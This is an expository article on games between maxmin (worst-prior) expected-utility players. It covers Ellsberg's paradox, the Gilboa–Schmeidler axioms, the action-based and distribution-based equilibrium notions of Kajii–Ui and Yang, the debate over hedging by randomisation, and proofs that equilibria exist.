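# Games Between Players Who Guard Against the Worst Prior

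## What does it mean to judge a choice by its worst prior?

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend partly on what other people choose. Often the results also depend on facts that the players do not know when they move, such as how much oil lies under a stretch of seabed or how high a rival firm's costs are. A *state* is a full description of those facts. The standard theory gives each player a *prior*, which is one probability distribution over the states, and assumes that the player takes the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average of its utilities in the different states, weighted by the probabilities of the states.

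Some players cannot settle on one prior. A *worst-case player* holds a set of priors, calculates an action's expected utility under each one, and values the action at the lowest result.

A player chooses between two options, T and B, without knowing which of two states holds. T gives a utility of 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while B gives 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2. If the player assigns probability p to state 1, the expected utility is 4p from T and 3 − 2p from B, so T is better whenever p exceeds one half. If the player knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected utility of T could be as low as 1.2, at p = 0.3, and that of B as low as 1.6, at p = 0.7. A worst-case player compares these two minimums and ranks B above T. An expected-utility player, who picks a single value for p, may well rank T above B.

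### Ellsberg's urns

In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they had assigned a single probability to each uncertain event. But in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described bets on which many sensible people break the axioms and stand by their choices.

One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for both colours they preferred to bet on the known urn. No prior fits those answers, because it would have to give red and black from the unknown urn each a probability below one half, and the two probabilities must add up to one.

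Ellsberg's other example uses one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A winning bet pays 100 dollars.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest payment | Lowest expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| II: black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| III: red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33.3 |
| IV: black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |

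People usually prefer I to II and IV to III. The first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the reverse, since yellow adds the same probability to both III and IV. Together, these preferences violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which, if two bets pay the same in some state (here, yellow), the size of that common payment should not affect which bet the player prefers.

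Plain pessimism about outcomes does not explain the pattern either, as Ellsberg pointed out. The worst result of each of the four bets is a payment of nothing, so someone who considered only the worst result would be indifferent among them. But the bettor knows that a third of the balls are red and that black's share is between zero and two thirds. The last column of the table gives the lowest expected payment over that range of priors, which is higher for I than for II and higher for IV than for III.

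Ellsberg collected the answers informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though Savage was among the people who kept the offending preferences on reflection. Ellsberg did not want the worst expectation to decide everything, since that would throw away probability judgments with evidence behind them. Ellsberg's own rule scores an option by ρ times its expected utility under a best-guess prior, plus 1 − ρ times its lowest expected utility, where ρ is the person's confidence in the guess. This is equivalent to moving every prior in the set a fraction ρ of the way towards the best guess, then applying the worst-prior rule to the smaller set that results. With ρ at one quarter and a best guess of equal thirds, the range for black narrows from 0–2/3 to 1/12–7/12. Much of the complaint that the worst-prior rule is too gloomy is therefore about the width of the set.

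### The rule and its axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned the idea into a theory of choice, and a journal published it in 1989. An option f yields a lottery over outcomes in each state. With u for the player's utility function and C for the prior set, the value of f is

$$V(f)=\min_{P\in C}E_P[u(f)].$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler listed six conditions on a player's preferences and proved that this formula describes exactly the preferences that meet all six.

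Four of the conditions are routine. First, the player can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive. Second, a small enough change in a mixture does not overturn a strict preference. Third, an option that does at least as well as another in every state ranks at least as high. Fourth, the player is not indifferent among all options.

The other two axioms matter most. *Certainty-independence* requires that a player who prefers f to g keeps that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same option that yields one fixed lottery in every state. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

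Classical expected utility requires more than certainty-independence. It requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when each is mixed with any third option, and T and B show why a worst-case player cannot meet this requirement. B beats T by 1.6 to 1.2, but mixing each of them half and half with B reverses the ranking. B mixed with itself is still worth 1.6, while half T and half B pays 2.5 in state 1 and 1.5 in state 2, so its lowest expected utility is 1.8. The ranking reverses because B offsets the weakness of T but not its own. If T and B are instead mixed half and half with a sure payment of 2, B stays ahead, 1.8 to 1.6, because a sure payment cannot offset the weakness of either option.

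In their proof, Gilboa and Schmeidler construct the set of priors, C, from the preferences. For each option, they find a prior under which that option's expected utility equals its value and every other option's expected utility is at least its own value. C is the smallest closed convex set containing all these priors and the only closed convex set that fits the preferences. Because C is derived from choices, a wide set may reflect limited information or a cautious temperament, and the theorem does not distinguish between the two.

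*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) presents the worst-prior rule alongside two alternatives. Schmeidler's Choquet model replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up as probabilities do. In the other model, the player puts a prior over the priors and dislikes a wide spread of expected utilities. The worst-prior rule is the easiest of the three to compute by hand, and it makes the sharpest predictions about when a player will want to randomise.

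### Why a mixture can beat both of its parts

Suppose the player chooses T with probability q and B otherwise. Under a prior p the mixture is worth

$$4pq+(3-2p)(1-q),$$

which, for a fixed p, is a straight line in q. At p = 0.3 the line is 2.4 − 1.2q. At p = 0.7 it is 1.6 + 1.2q. The lines for all the other priors run between these two. The worst-case value follows whichever line is lower, so it climbs from 1.6 at q = 0 until the lines cross at q = 1/3, and then falls to 1.2 at q = 1. At the crossing it is 2. A player who takes T one time in three gets 2 on average in state 1 and 2 on average in state 2, so it no longer matters which prior is right.

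The value is the lower edge of a bundle of straight lines, which can bend downwards but never upwards, so it is *concave* in q. A mixture is therefore worth at least the weighted average of its parts, and here it is worth more than either T or B alone. T does badly when state 1 is unlikely and B does badly when it is likely, so no single prior is the worst for both. Randomising to exploit this is called *hedging*. An expected-utility player has only one line, which is never higher in the middle than at both ends, so such a player never strictly gains by randomising.

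Hedging is not always worthwhile for a worst-case player either. Let p lie between 0.6 and 0.8. T is now worth at least 2.4 and B at least 1.4. The one-third mixture still guarantees 2, but the player chooses T because it has the highest expected utility under every prior in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls choosing f over g "objectively rational" when f does at least as well under each prior, and "subjectively rational" when f's minimum expected utility is at least as high. With the first interval, choosing B over T was only subjectively rational, since T is better at p = 0.6.

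The hedging calculation assumes that the player values a mixture state by state, as if the die were rolled after the state was fixed. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, distinguish this from a die rolled before the state is fixed. In that case the player ends up with either T or B, unhedged, and the average of their values is about 1.47, less than B alone. The two notions of equilibrium for such games arise from this question of what a player's own randomising is worth.

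Akita and Nakamura also discuss Machina's example against the rule. A box holds 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple. One bet pays 100 on red, 100 on blue, 200 on green and nothing on purple. Another pays 100 on red, 200 on blue, 100 on green and nothing on purple. The first bet's expected payoff depends on one unknown split and the second's on two, so someone who dislikes ambiguity would naturally prefer the first. If the prior set treats the two splits alike and lets them vary independently, the worst-prior rule gives both bets the same value, because it considers only the lowest expected payoff and not the number of unknowns behind it.

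The set of priors has to be *closed*, which for an interval means that it includes its endpoints. If p could be anything strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected utility of T could get arbitrarily close to 1.2 without reaching it, so there would be no worst prior. When the set is closed and there are finitely many states, some prior in the set always attains the minimum.

However, the set does not need to contain weighted averages of its members. If it contained only the priors 0.3 and 0.7 instead of the whole interval, every value above would stay the same. Expected utility under a weighted average of two priors is the same weighted average of their expected utilities, which is never below the smaller of the two. Gilboa and Schmeidler require a convex set, which contains all such averages, because otherwise the two-member set and the whole interval would both describe the same player.

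The worst-prior rule is easy to confuse with an older rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, who recommended judging a decision by its worst state when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Wald's rule is the special case in which the set of priors contains every distribution, including those that put all the probability on a single state. T is then worth 0 and B is worth 1, while the best mixture still puts one third on T and is worth 2. But Wald's rule ignores partial knowledge. A player who follows it and learns that p lies between 0.6 and 0.8 still chooses the mixture worth 2, although T would have an expected payoff of at least 2.4. Statisticians still study how the two rules are related. *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk* (2026) adapts the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms to the choice of an estimator, where uncertainty aversion means a liking for a coin flip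 between two equally good estimators.

### From one chooser to several

So far, one person has been choosing alone. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, supplied the framework for several players. If two competing firms do not know each other's costs, firm 1 has to guess firm 2's costs, then firm 2's guess about firm 1's costs, then firm 2's guess about firm 1's guess, and so on forever. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery, held before the game begins, that fixes each firm's costs and how much each firm knows about the other. Both firms know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own part of the result, which is called its *type*.

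A strategy is a plan that specifies an action, possibly randomised, for every type the player might be. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type of every player maximises expected utility, given the other players' strategies and the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives once the player knows their own type.

Suppose a rival firm has low costs in state 1 and high costs in state 2, and it plans to expand if its costs are low and hold back if they are high. A player who knows this plan may still not know whether the rival will expand. The player is uncertain only about the state, but the rival's type (its costs), and therefore its behaviour, depends on the state. Given the plan, each of the player's actions gives one payoff in each state, just as T and B do.

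Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, keep Harsanyi's states and types but drop the single common prior. In their view, players can often list the possible states but have little idea how likely each one is. Each player in their model has a closed set of priors, which may differ from the other players' sets, and a rule for updating it on private information. The player then judges each action by the worst prior that remains. If every player's set contains only the same single prior, the model reduces to Harsanyi's.

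Yang (2017), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Players' Ambiguities on External Factors*, allowed infinitely many states and actions and called the result the *alarmists' game*, because its players are "on the highest alert to guard against the worst scenario". Yang also limits the players' doubt to outside facts, as in an auction for drilling rights where the bidders are big oil companies that know each other well but do not know the oil field. The opposite case is Yang's *enterprising game*, whose players value each action by its highest expected utility over the set of priors. With p between 0.3 and 0.7, an enterprising player values T at 2.8 and B at 2.4. The value now follows the upper edge of the bundle of lines, which bends the other way, so no mixture is worth more than the better of its parts.

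## What counts as an equilibrium when players may prefer to randomise?

For expected-utility players, the equilibria are the same whether someone who mixes two actions really tosses a coin or is merely unpredictable to everybody else. The equilibria can differ for worst-case players, because such a player may prefer tossing a coin between two actions to choosing either one outright.

### The game and the worst-case payoff

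Kajii and Ui's game has finitely many players, actions and states. In state $\omega$, player $i$ observes a signal $\tau_i(\omega)$, which is the player's type $t_i$, and then chooses an action. The player's payoff is $u_i(a,\omega)$, where $a$ is the list of everyone's actions. A strategy $\sigma_i$ gives the probability that each type chooses each action.

After learning $t_i$, the player holds a closed set of distributions over the states that are still possible, written $\Phi_i(t_i)$. For Kajii and Ui, it is what the updating rule leaves of the prior set, while Yang attaches a set to each type directly. Now suppose that player $i$ picks actions with probabilities $\mu_i$, while the others, marked $-i$, follow the strategies $\sigma_{-i}$. Under a single distribution $Q$ from the set, the player's expected utility is

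$$U_i(\mu_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid Q)=\sum_{\omega}Q(\omega)\sum_{a_i,\,a_{-i}}\mu_i(a_i)\,\sigma_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid\tau_{-i}(\omega))\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\omega),$$

and the worst-case payoff is the lowest such value:

$$V_i(\mu_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid t_i)=\min_{Q\in\Phi_i(t_i)}U_i(\mu_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid Q).$$

The minimum runs over $Q$ alone. The player knows the others' strategies, including the odds with which they randomise, and treats those odds as ordinary probabilities.

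Option T from earlier is worth 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, but the 4 may itself be an average. For example, T might pay 6 in state 1 if a rival firm holds back and 2 if it expands, and the rival, whose costs are low in that state, might expand half the time. The player first averages 6 and 2 to get 4, and only then looks for the worst probability p of state 1 between 0.3 and 0.7, which is 0.3 and makes T worth 1.2. If a high-cost rival never expands, the overall chance of expansion is p/2, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.35 only because the player is unsure of the rival's costs.

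Other models also let players doubt each other's strategies. Yang defends leaving out this doubt with the example of a hunting party, in which each hunter only chooses whether to cooperate, while the stags, hares and weather can combine in millions of ways. Kajii and Ui prefer to represent any extra doubt as additional states rather than as a vague suspicion about opponents. This keeps the mathematics close to Harsanyi's, although one of his shortcuts no longer works. With a single prior, a modeller can merge all the states that assign the same types to the players and average their payoffs. With several priors there is no single average, so merging the states can change the game.

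### Two definitions

Lo (1994), in *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty*, describes two ways to interpret an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the first, the player actually randomises. An employer with time to monitor only one of two workers may use a random device to decide which. In the second, the player just takes an action, and the probabilities describe what the other players expect that player to do.

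Both readings impose the same condition on expected-utility players. Such a player values a mixture at the weighted average of its parts, so a mixture is best exactly when every action in it is best. For a worst-case player, either direction of this equivalence can fail. A best mixture can contain an action that is not best. For example, the one-third mixture of T and B was best even though T was not.

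A mixture of best actions can also fall short of the best mixture. Lo takes an example from Dow and Werlang in which the player is unsure about the opponent's action rather than the state. Action U pays −2 against L and 0 against R, while D pays 1 against L and −1 against R. The player thinks the probability of R is between 0.6 and 0.9. U and D are then each worth −0.8, so every mixture of them consists of best actions, but only the even mixture reaches the highest value, −0.5.

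With the equivalence gone, there are two definitions to choose from. A profile of strategies σ is an *action-based equilibrium* if, for every player and type, each action with positive probability does at least as well as any other pure action:

$$\sigma_i(a_i\mid t_i)>0\ \Rightarrow\ V_i(a_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid t_i)\ge V_i(a_i',\sigma_{-i}\mid t_i)\ \text{ for all } a_i'.$$

It is a *distribution-based equilibrium* if, for every player and type, the randomised action as a whole does at least as well as any other randomised action:

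$$V_i(\sigma_i(t_i),\sigma_{-i}\mid t_i)\ge V_i(\mu_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid t_i)\ \text{ for all } \mu_i.$$

The terms "distribution-based" and "action-based" are Yang's. Kajii and Ui call a distribution-based equilibrium a *mixed equilibrium* and an action-based one an *equilibrium in beliefs*. They borrow the latter term from Vincent Crawford, who introduced it in 1990 for players who assign probabilities but do not value a mixture at the average of its parts. In an equilibrium in beliefs, no player randomises. Each player takes one of their best actions, and the others, who cannot tell which, hold the beliefs that σ describes. The term can mislead readers of the wider literature, because Lo's similarly named "Beliefs Equilibrium" lets players compare mixtures and so belongs with the distribution-based notion.

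Kajii and Ui prove that their finite game always has at least one equilibrium of each kind.

### A game that separates them

Kajii and Ui show how much the two notions can differ in a game with two players and two states. Player 2 sees the state and earns 10 for choosing the action with the same number, and nothing otherwise. So under either definition, player 2 plays action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. Player 1 does not see the state, regards every distribution over the two states as possible, and has three actions.

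| Player 1's choice | State 1 | State 2 | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| β | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α or β, half each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Player 1's only best pure action is γ, so player 1 chooses γ in the unique action-based equilibrium. If player 1 may compare mixtures, the worst-case payoff is ten times the smaller of the probabilities of α and β, plus the probability of γ. Each percentage point moved from γ and split evenly between α and β adds 0.04 to this payoff, so in the unique distribution-based equilibrium player 1 plays α and β with probability one half each.

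The action-based equilibrium, γ, fails the distribution-based test because 1 is less than 5. The distribution-based equilibrium, the even mixture, fails the action-based test because α alone is worth less than γ. So in general, neither set of equilibria contains the other.

The size of the gap depends on how little player 1 knows. If player 1 knows only that the probability of state 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, α and β are each worth 3, so player 1 would not choose γ, which pays 1. Every mixture of α and β is then part of an action-based equilibrium, including the even mixture, which is still the only distribution-based choice. γ can be part of an action-based equilibrium only if player 1 thinks that the probability of each state could be as low as 0.1. Player 1 needs less uncertainty to choose a safe action that pays more. In a nearly identical game of Lo's, the safe action pays 4, and a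 player with the range from 0.3 to 0.7 would choose it over either gamble.

The two notions coincide when each player has a single prior, and Yang proves this for games with infinitely many actions too. Kajii and Ui note that in the finite game they also coincide if each player has only one distribution left after learning their type, even if the player began with many. In every game, a distribution-based equilibrium in which nobody randomises is also an action-based equilibrium, since a pure action that does at least as well as every mixture also does at least as well as every pure action. The reverse is false, as γ shows.

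Yang describes distribution-based equilibria as "harder to come by", because each choice has to be at least as good as more alternatives. This fits Yang's enterprising game, whose players assume the best prior, since with finitely many possible payoffs every distribution-based equilibrium of that game is also action-based. The remark is less accurate for worst-case players, since the game with α, β and γ has exactly one equilibrium of each kind.

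### Which notion is right?

The obvious objection to the action-based notion is that player 1 settles for γ. A fair coin toss between α and β gives an average payoff of 5 in both states, while γ gives 1, so the toss *dominates* γ, meaning that it is better whatever the state is. Kajii and Ui report that Lo uses essentially this example in the published version of the paper to argue for the distribution-based notion. A pessimistic player gives a very low value to α and β, and so passes up a perfect hedge. In the working-paper version, Lo finds no compelling theoretical case for either approach and concludes that both deserve study.

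Kajii and Ui answer that both notions make sense. The action-based notion assumes that players never randomise, so the toss is not an option and nothing player 1 can do beats γ. They also think that a dominated choice can be worth modelling, because the other players have to respond to it. A further objection is that when players are unsure of each other's strategies, it can be unclear which of an opponent's actions a player is supposed to expect, and the action-based definition depends on which actions those are. This problem does not arise when strategies are ordinary probabilities and only the state is ambiguous.

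This defence needs a reason why player 1 cannot randomise, and coins are easy to come by. But the distribution-based notion also has a problem, which arises after the coin has landed. Suppose the coin selects α. Player 1 has learned nothing about the state, so α is still worth 0, while γ is worth 1 and another toss is worth 5. A player who judges the options afresh will keep tossing and never act on the result. An expected-utility player has no reason to toss again, because every action in that player's best mixture is already a best action. The distribution-based notion therefore requires player 1 to commit to the coin's result.

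Yang offers a practical reading of each notion. For the distribution-based notion, each player has a random number generator and must follow an agreed rule that turns its output into an action. The output is private during the game and public afterwards, so anyone can check later whether the player obeyed. For the action-based notion, the game is one of many similar encounters, and a player is free to pick the action each time as long as the long-run frequencies match the strategy. The player loses nothing in any single encounter by keeping to those frequencies, because every action in the mixture is equally good.

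The two notions divide real cases fairly well. The distribution-based notion fits a tax office that must draw its audits by a published procedure. The action-based notion fits a firm that sets a price with no outside check on how it chose, unless the firm can make itself follow the result of its own randomisation.

### Does a coin tossed beforehand hedge at all?

Even a player who will certainly obey the coin may doubt that it helps. The debate goes back to 1961, when Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that anyone offered bets on the unknown urn should toss a fair coin and bet on red after heads and on black after tails. Whatever colour is drawn, the chance of winning is one half, as with the known urn, so Raiffa argued that there is no reason to prefer the known one.

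Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three gaps in this argument. One is the problem of obeying the coin. Another is that Ellsberg's questions fixed the colour in advance, so his subjects had nothing to randomise over. The third, and the most important for games, is that the toss can be evaluated in more than one way. Raiffa evaluated it for each colour of ball, and the chance of winning is one half whether the ball is red or black. One can also evaluate it for each side of the coin. After heads the person holds a bet on red from an urn of unknown composition, and after tails a bet on black from the same urn. Both bets are ambiguous, so the toss has not removed the ambiguity. Saito regards the two evaluations as equally legitimate.

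The two views match the two dice that Akita and Nakamura distinguish, one rolled after the state is fixed and the other before. Saito's earlier paper, *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2011), also treats the timing as crucial. In Lo's view, the order of events that matters is the one the player perceives. The worst-case payoff formula applies to a mixture only if the player sees the state as already fixed, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory does not cover preferences over earlier rolls.

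In an auction for drilling rights, the oil is already under the seabed when the companies bid. On Lo's account, a bidder who takes the natural view that the oil was there before the bid was randomised could hedge by randomising. The case for hedging this way is weaker for a farmer who chooses a crop by coin toss in spring, because the summer's weather comes after the toss.

Saito turns the disagreement into a number δ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly a person believes that their own randomising removes the ambiguity. In the notation of the game, and leaving out the opponents' strategies, such a person chooses μ to maximise

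$$\delta\,V(\mu)+(1-\delta)\sum_{a}\mu(a)\,V(a).$$

The first term measures the value of the mixture as a whole, and the second averages the worst-case payoffs of its pure actions. When δ is 1, only the first term remains, and the person chooses as in a distribution-based equilibrium. When δ is 0, the average is highest exactly when μ uses only best pure actions, which is the condition for an action-based equilibrium. In the game with α, β and γ, the even mixture is worth 5δ, so player 1 randomises if δ is above one fifth and otherwise takes γ.

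Nobody can observe whether a person randomises mentally, so Saito infers δ from choices between menus. Suppose that a bet on the unknown urn pays 1 if it wins, and that the bettor allows for every possible composition. A menu with only the bet on red or only the bet on black is worth 0. A menu with both is worth δ/2, because the bettor can randomise between them. The amount someone would pay to add the second bet therefore shows how much they expect randomising to help.

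*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) derives partial hedging from an account of how the unknown probabilities arise. Before the player moves, nature (the theorists' name for whatever settles the facts) picks a *scenario*, which is a set of priors. After the player moves, nature picks a prior from that scenario. Tossing a coin to choose a move therefore protects the player against uncertainty about the scenario, but not against nature's later choice of prior.

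Suppose that in one scenario the probability of state 1 is at most 0.6, and in another it is at least 0.4. Together they allow every prior. In the first, α could be worth as little as 0 and β as little as 4, so an even toss between them is worth 2. The second gives the same result with α and β exchanged, so the toss is worth 2 overall, which still beats γ but falls well short of 5. The toss would be worth 0 if one scenario contained every prior, and the full 5 if each scenario contained a single prior. On this account, the timing that matters is when the probabilities are settled, which may be long before the state is.

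A different argument starts from *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that a plan which looks best beforehand still looks best when it is time to carry it out. *Randomization and dynamic consistency* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2016) shows that a dynamically consistent person is indifferent to coins tossed before the ambiguity resolves, though they may strictly prefer some coins tossed after it. The endless retossing in the game with α, β and γ suggests why, since anyone who strictly wanted the early toss would regret its result as soon as it came up. This counts against the distribution-based notion when the states are still to be drawn, unless the players can commit themselves.

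Assuming that players fully trust randomisation also has a drawback, because it removes much of what makes worst-case players distinctive. Saito cites a 2013 result by Christoph Kuzmics that people behave as if ambiguity did not matter to them if they can randomise mentally, stick to the outcome and believe that randomising removes the ambiguity.

Random devices can also be ambiguous. A player might act on the colour of a ball drawn from an Ellsberg urn instead of the toss of a fair coin. Yang mentions two such models. Sophie Bade lets players base their actions on outside factors that their opponents cannot observe, and Riedel and Sass let players choose how ambiguous their random devices are. Both models reintroduce doubt about opponents' behaviour.

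Experiments provide some evidence on how people regard such coins. Experimenters often ask a subject several questions and pay for only one, chosen at random. This payment rule is a randomising device, since someone who bets on red in one question and on black in another holds something close to Raiffa's toss. Baillon and colleagues (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects combined the questions into one problem, while the rest treated each question separately. Only those who combine the questions can get a hedge from the draw, so a theory that gives everyone the same attitude to randomising will misdescribe many people. The split also matters for Yang's long-run reading of action-based equilibrium, because a player who adds up the results of many encounters could hedge by alternating between α and β, and would not settle for γ.

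*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) reports laboratory experiments in which subjects did not fully understand the problem at first, and further clarification moved their choices towards the models of ambiguity aversion. If ambiguity aversion were a mistake that tossing a coin could correct, as Raiffa argued, better understanding should have reduced it.

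## When does an equilibrium exist?

Kajii and Ui prove that every finite game between worst-case players has an equilibrium of each kind. They follow the method John Nash used in 1950 for ordinary games, which is to work out every player's best replies and then look for a profile in which everyone is playing one. The only addition is the minimum over priors, so most of the proof consists of checking that each step still holds with this minimum.

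### The proof for finite games

Kajii and Ui treat each type of each player as a separate player who chooses one randomised action. A profile σ is a finite list of probabilities. The set of all profiles is *convex*, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, and *compact*, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded. Let B(σ) be the set of profiles in which every type plays a best reply to σ. An equilibrium is a *fixed point* of B, meaning a profile that belongs to its own set of best replies, σ ∈ B(σ).

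Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if B(σ) is non-empty and convex for every σ, and if B has a *closed graph*. A closed graph means that when a sequence of profiles converges to σ, and best replies to those profiles converge to ρ, then ρ is a best reply to σ. When a profile is a single number between 0 and 1, the best replies to each σ can be plotted above it in a square. Under Kakutani's conditions, the plot runs from the left side of the square to the right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where the reply equals σ. If the best replies to some σ were 0 and 1 but nothing in between, the plot could jump over the diagonal.

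For the distribution-based notion, the first thing to check is that the worst-case payoff $V_i$ is continuous. Let $h(\omega)$ be the player's expected payoff in state $\omega$, averaged over everyone's randomising. It is a sum of products of probabilities, so a small change in the strategies changes it only slightly. Suppose that some change moves $h(\omega)$ by at most ε in every state. The expected utility under a distribution $Q$ is a weighted average of the $h(\omega)$, so it also moves by at most ε, whatever $Q$ is. If every number in a collection moves by at most ε, so does the lowest:

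$$\Big|\min_{Q}\sum_\omega Q(\omega)h(\omega)-\min_{Q}\sum_\omega Q(\omega)h'(\omega)\Big|\le\max_\omega|h(\omega)-h'(\omega)|\le\varepsilon.$$

The worst prior can jump. In the earlier choice between T and B, it switches from 0.7 to 0.3 as the probability of T rises past one third, but the value of the mixture does not jump there.

$V_i$ is also concave in the player's own mixture, for the same reason as in the choice between T and B: under each prior the value is linear in the mixture, and $V_i$ is the lowest of these values. For two mixtures μ and μ′ and a weight λ between 0 and 1, this means that

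$$V_i(\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)\mu')\ge\lambda V_i(\mu)+(1-\lambda)V_i(\mu').$$

The best replies satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. A continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum, so a best reply always exists. If μ and μ′ both reach the maximum, concavity makes every convex combination of them worth at least as much, so the best replies form a convex set. The graph is also closed. If μ¹, μ², … are best replies to a sequence of opposing strategies and both sequences converge, each μᵏ is at least as good as any fixed alternative ν. By continuity, this inequality also holds in the limit, so the limit of the μᵏ is a best reply to the limit of the opposing strategies. A distribution-based equilibrium therefore exists by Kakutani's theorem.

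The proof needs only weak assumptions about the priors. Players may have different sets of priors, and any updating rule works as long as it leaves every type with a non-empty closed set of distributions. Kajii and Ui also require each prior to give every type a positive probability, since Bayes' rule is undefined for a signal of probability zero.

### Why the action-based proof needs no concavity

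An action-based best reply is any mixture of best pure actions. One exists because the player has finitely many actions, so at least one must be best. The set of these best replies is convex because combining two mixtures of best actions gives another. None of this requires the player to value a mixture, so the player's attitude to randomising doesn't matter.

In the game with actions α, β and γ, the probability of state 1 can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Every mixture of α and β is an action-based best reply, although a player who evaluated mixtures would give them different values, ranging from 3 to 5.

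Continuity still matters for showing that the graph is closed. Suppose a sequence of such replies converges to a limit that plays action *a* with positive probability. From some point on, the replies in the sequence must also play *a* with positive probability, so *a* is a best action against each of the corresponding opposing strategies. An action's worst-case payoff varies continuously with those strategies, so *a* is still a best action in the limit.

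Only the distribution-based proof therefore uses concavity. Action-based equilibria would still exist if a player valued actions quite differently, as long as the valuation was continuous.

### Infinitely many actions and states

Prices, bids and oil reserves can take infinitely many values. Yang allows infinitely many actions and states but keeps finitely many types for each player. Yang starts from preferences over *payoff-distribution vectors*, which list the lottery over payoffs that a player faces in each state, rather than from numbers. For example, a player might rank "ice cream when it is hot and beef stew when it is cold" above an even chance of either dish in any weather. The preferences must be transitive and continuous, but a player may be unable to compare some pairs of vectors.

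Such a game always has an action-based equilibrium, and it also has a distribution-based equilibrium if the preferences are convex (Yang's Theorem 1). Convex means that a vector no better than either of two others is also no better than any mixture of them. For players who can compare any two vectors, convexity is the same as ambiguity aversion. The proof is the same as in the finite case, except that it uses the Fan–Glicksberg theorem, which extends Kakutani's to the infinite-dimensional space of distributions over infinitely many actions. Worst-case players have continuous and convex preferences, so the alarmists' game has equilibria of both kinds (Corollary 2).

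The assumptions behind these results do different jobs.

| Assumption | What it secures |
|---|---|
| Finitely many types | The game has finitely many type-players, each with one distribution over actions to choose |
| Compact action spaces | A best action exists; someone paid whatever number they name, without limit, has none |
| Compact state space | A small change of strategy has a uniformly small effect across all the states |
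| Compact payoff spaces | Continuous utilities are bounded, so expected utilities are finite |
| Continuous payoffs | Nearby actions give nearby payoffs in each state |
| Closed prior sets | Some prior in the set attains the minimum |

Yang also requires the states that produce different combinations of types to form separate closed sets. This holds automatically if a state is a list of everyone's types together with some further facts. The only assumption that could be dropped without affecting existence is that the set of priors is closed. An interval of priors without its endpoints may have no worst member, but the greatest lower bound of the expected utilities (the *infimum*) equals the minimum over the closed interval, so the player would rank all options the same way.

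Continuity is harder to establish than in the finite game, because the infimum of infinitely many continuous functions can be discontinuous. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1. Option k has a loss only when the state lies strictly between 0 and 1/k, and the loss reaches its maximum of 1 in the middle of that band. As k grows, the loss at each state eventually becomes zero, so the expected loss under any single prior shrinks to zero. But if the player allows every prior, the worst one puts all the probability on the middle of the band, so the worst-case value is −1 for every k. The options approach one that never loses anything, and its worst-case value is 0.

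In this example each prior's expected loss shrinks, but some priors need a far larger k than others, and for any k there are priors whose loss has not started to shrink. The infimum needs a bound that holds for all the priors at once. Yang justifies the step only by remarking that the prior set does not change when the option does, which is not enough, since it does not change in the example either. The rest of Yang's set-up fills the gap. Payoffs are continuous on a compact set of actions and states, so a small enough change of strategy moves the expected payoff by less than ε in every state at once. The finite argument then applies word for word.

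### Small changes in the players' attitudes

A modeller can rarely know a player's prior set exactly, so it matters whether a small error can invalidate a predicted equilibrium. Yang's Theorem 2 gives partial assurance. It concerns a sequence of games that differ only in the players' preferences, where those preferences converge. If each game has an equilibrium and these equilibria also converge, their limit is an equilibrium of the limiting game. This property, called *upper hemicontinuity*, holds for both notions. Two preferences are close when every comparison in one lies near a comparison in the other that goes in the same direction.

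The game with α, β and γ shows that new equilibria can appear in the limit that no equilibrium of the nearby games comes close to. Let the probability of state 1 lie within w of one half. For every w above zero, player 1's only distribution-based choice is the even mixture of α and β, because any imbalance lowers the worst-case payoff. The even mixture remains an equilibrium at w = 0, as the theorem requires, but player 1's only prior is then one half, so every mixture of α and β is equally good.

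The action-based equilibria of this game change abruptly at a different point, where the lowest probability that player 1 allows for each state falls below 0.1 and γ replaces α and β. At exactly 0.1, all three actions tie and every mixture of them is an equilibrium, including those that are equilibria just above or just below 0.1.

Kajii and Ui give an example of a game whose equilibrium jumps when one probability reaches zero, but this does not contradict Theorem 2. In their game, the priors change smoothly but the updated sets jump, so the players' preferences after learning their types also jump.

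### A game between optimists with no equilibrium

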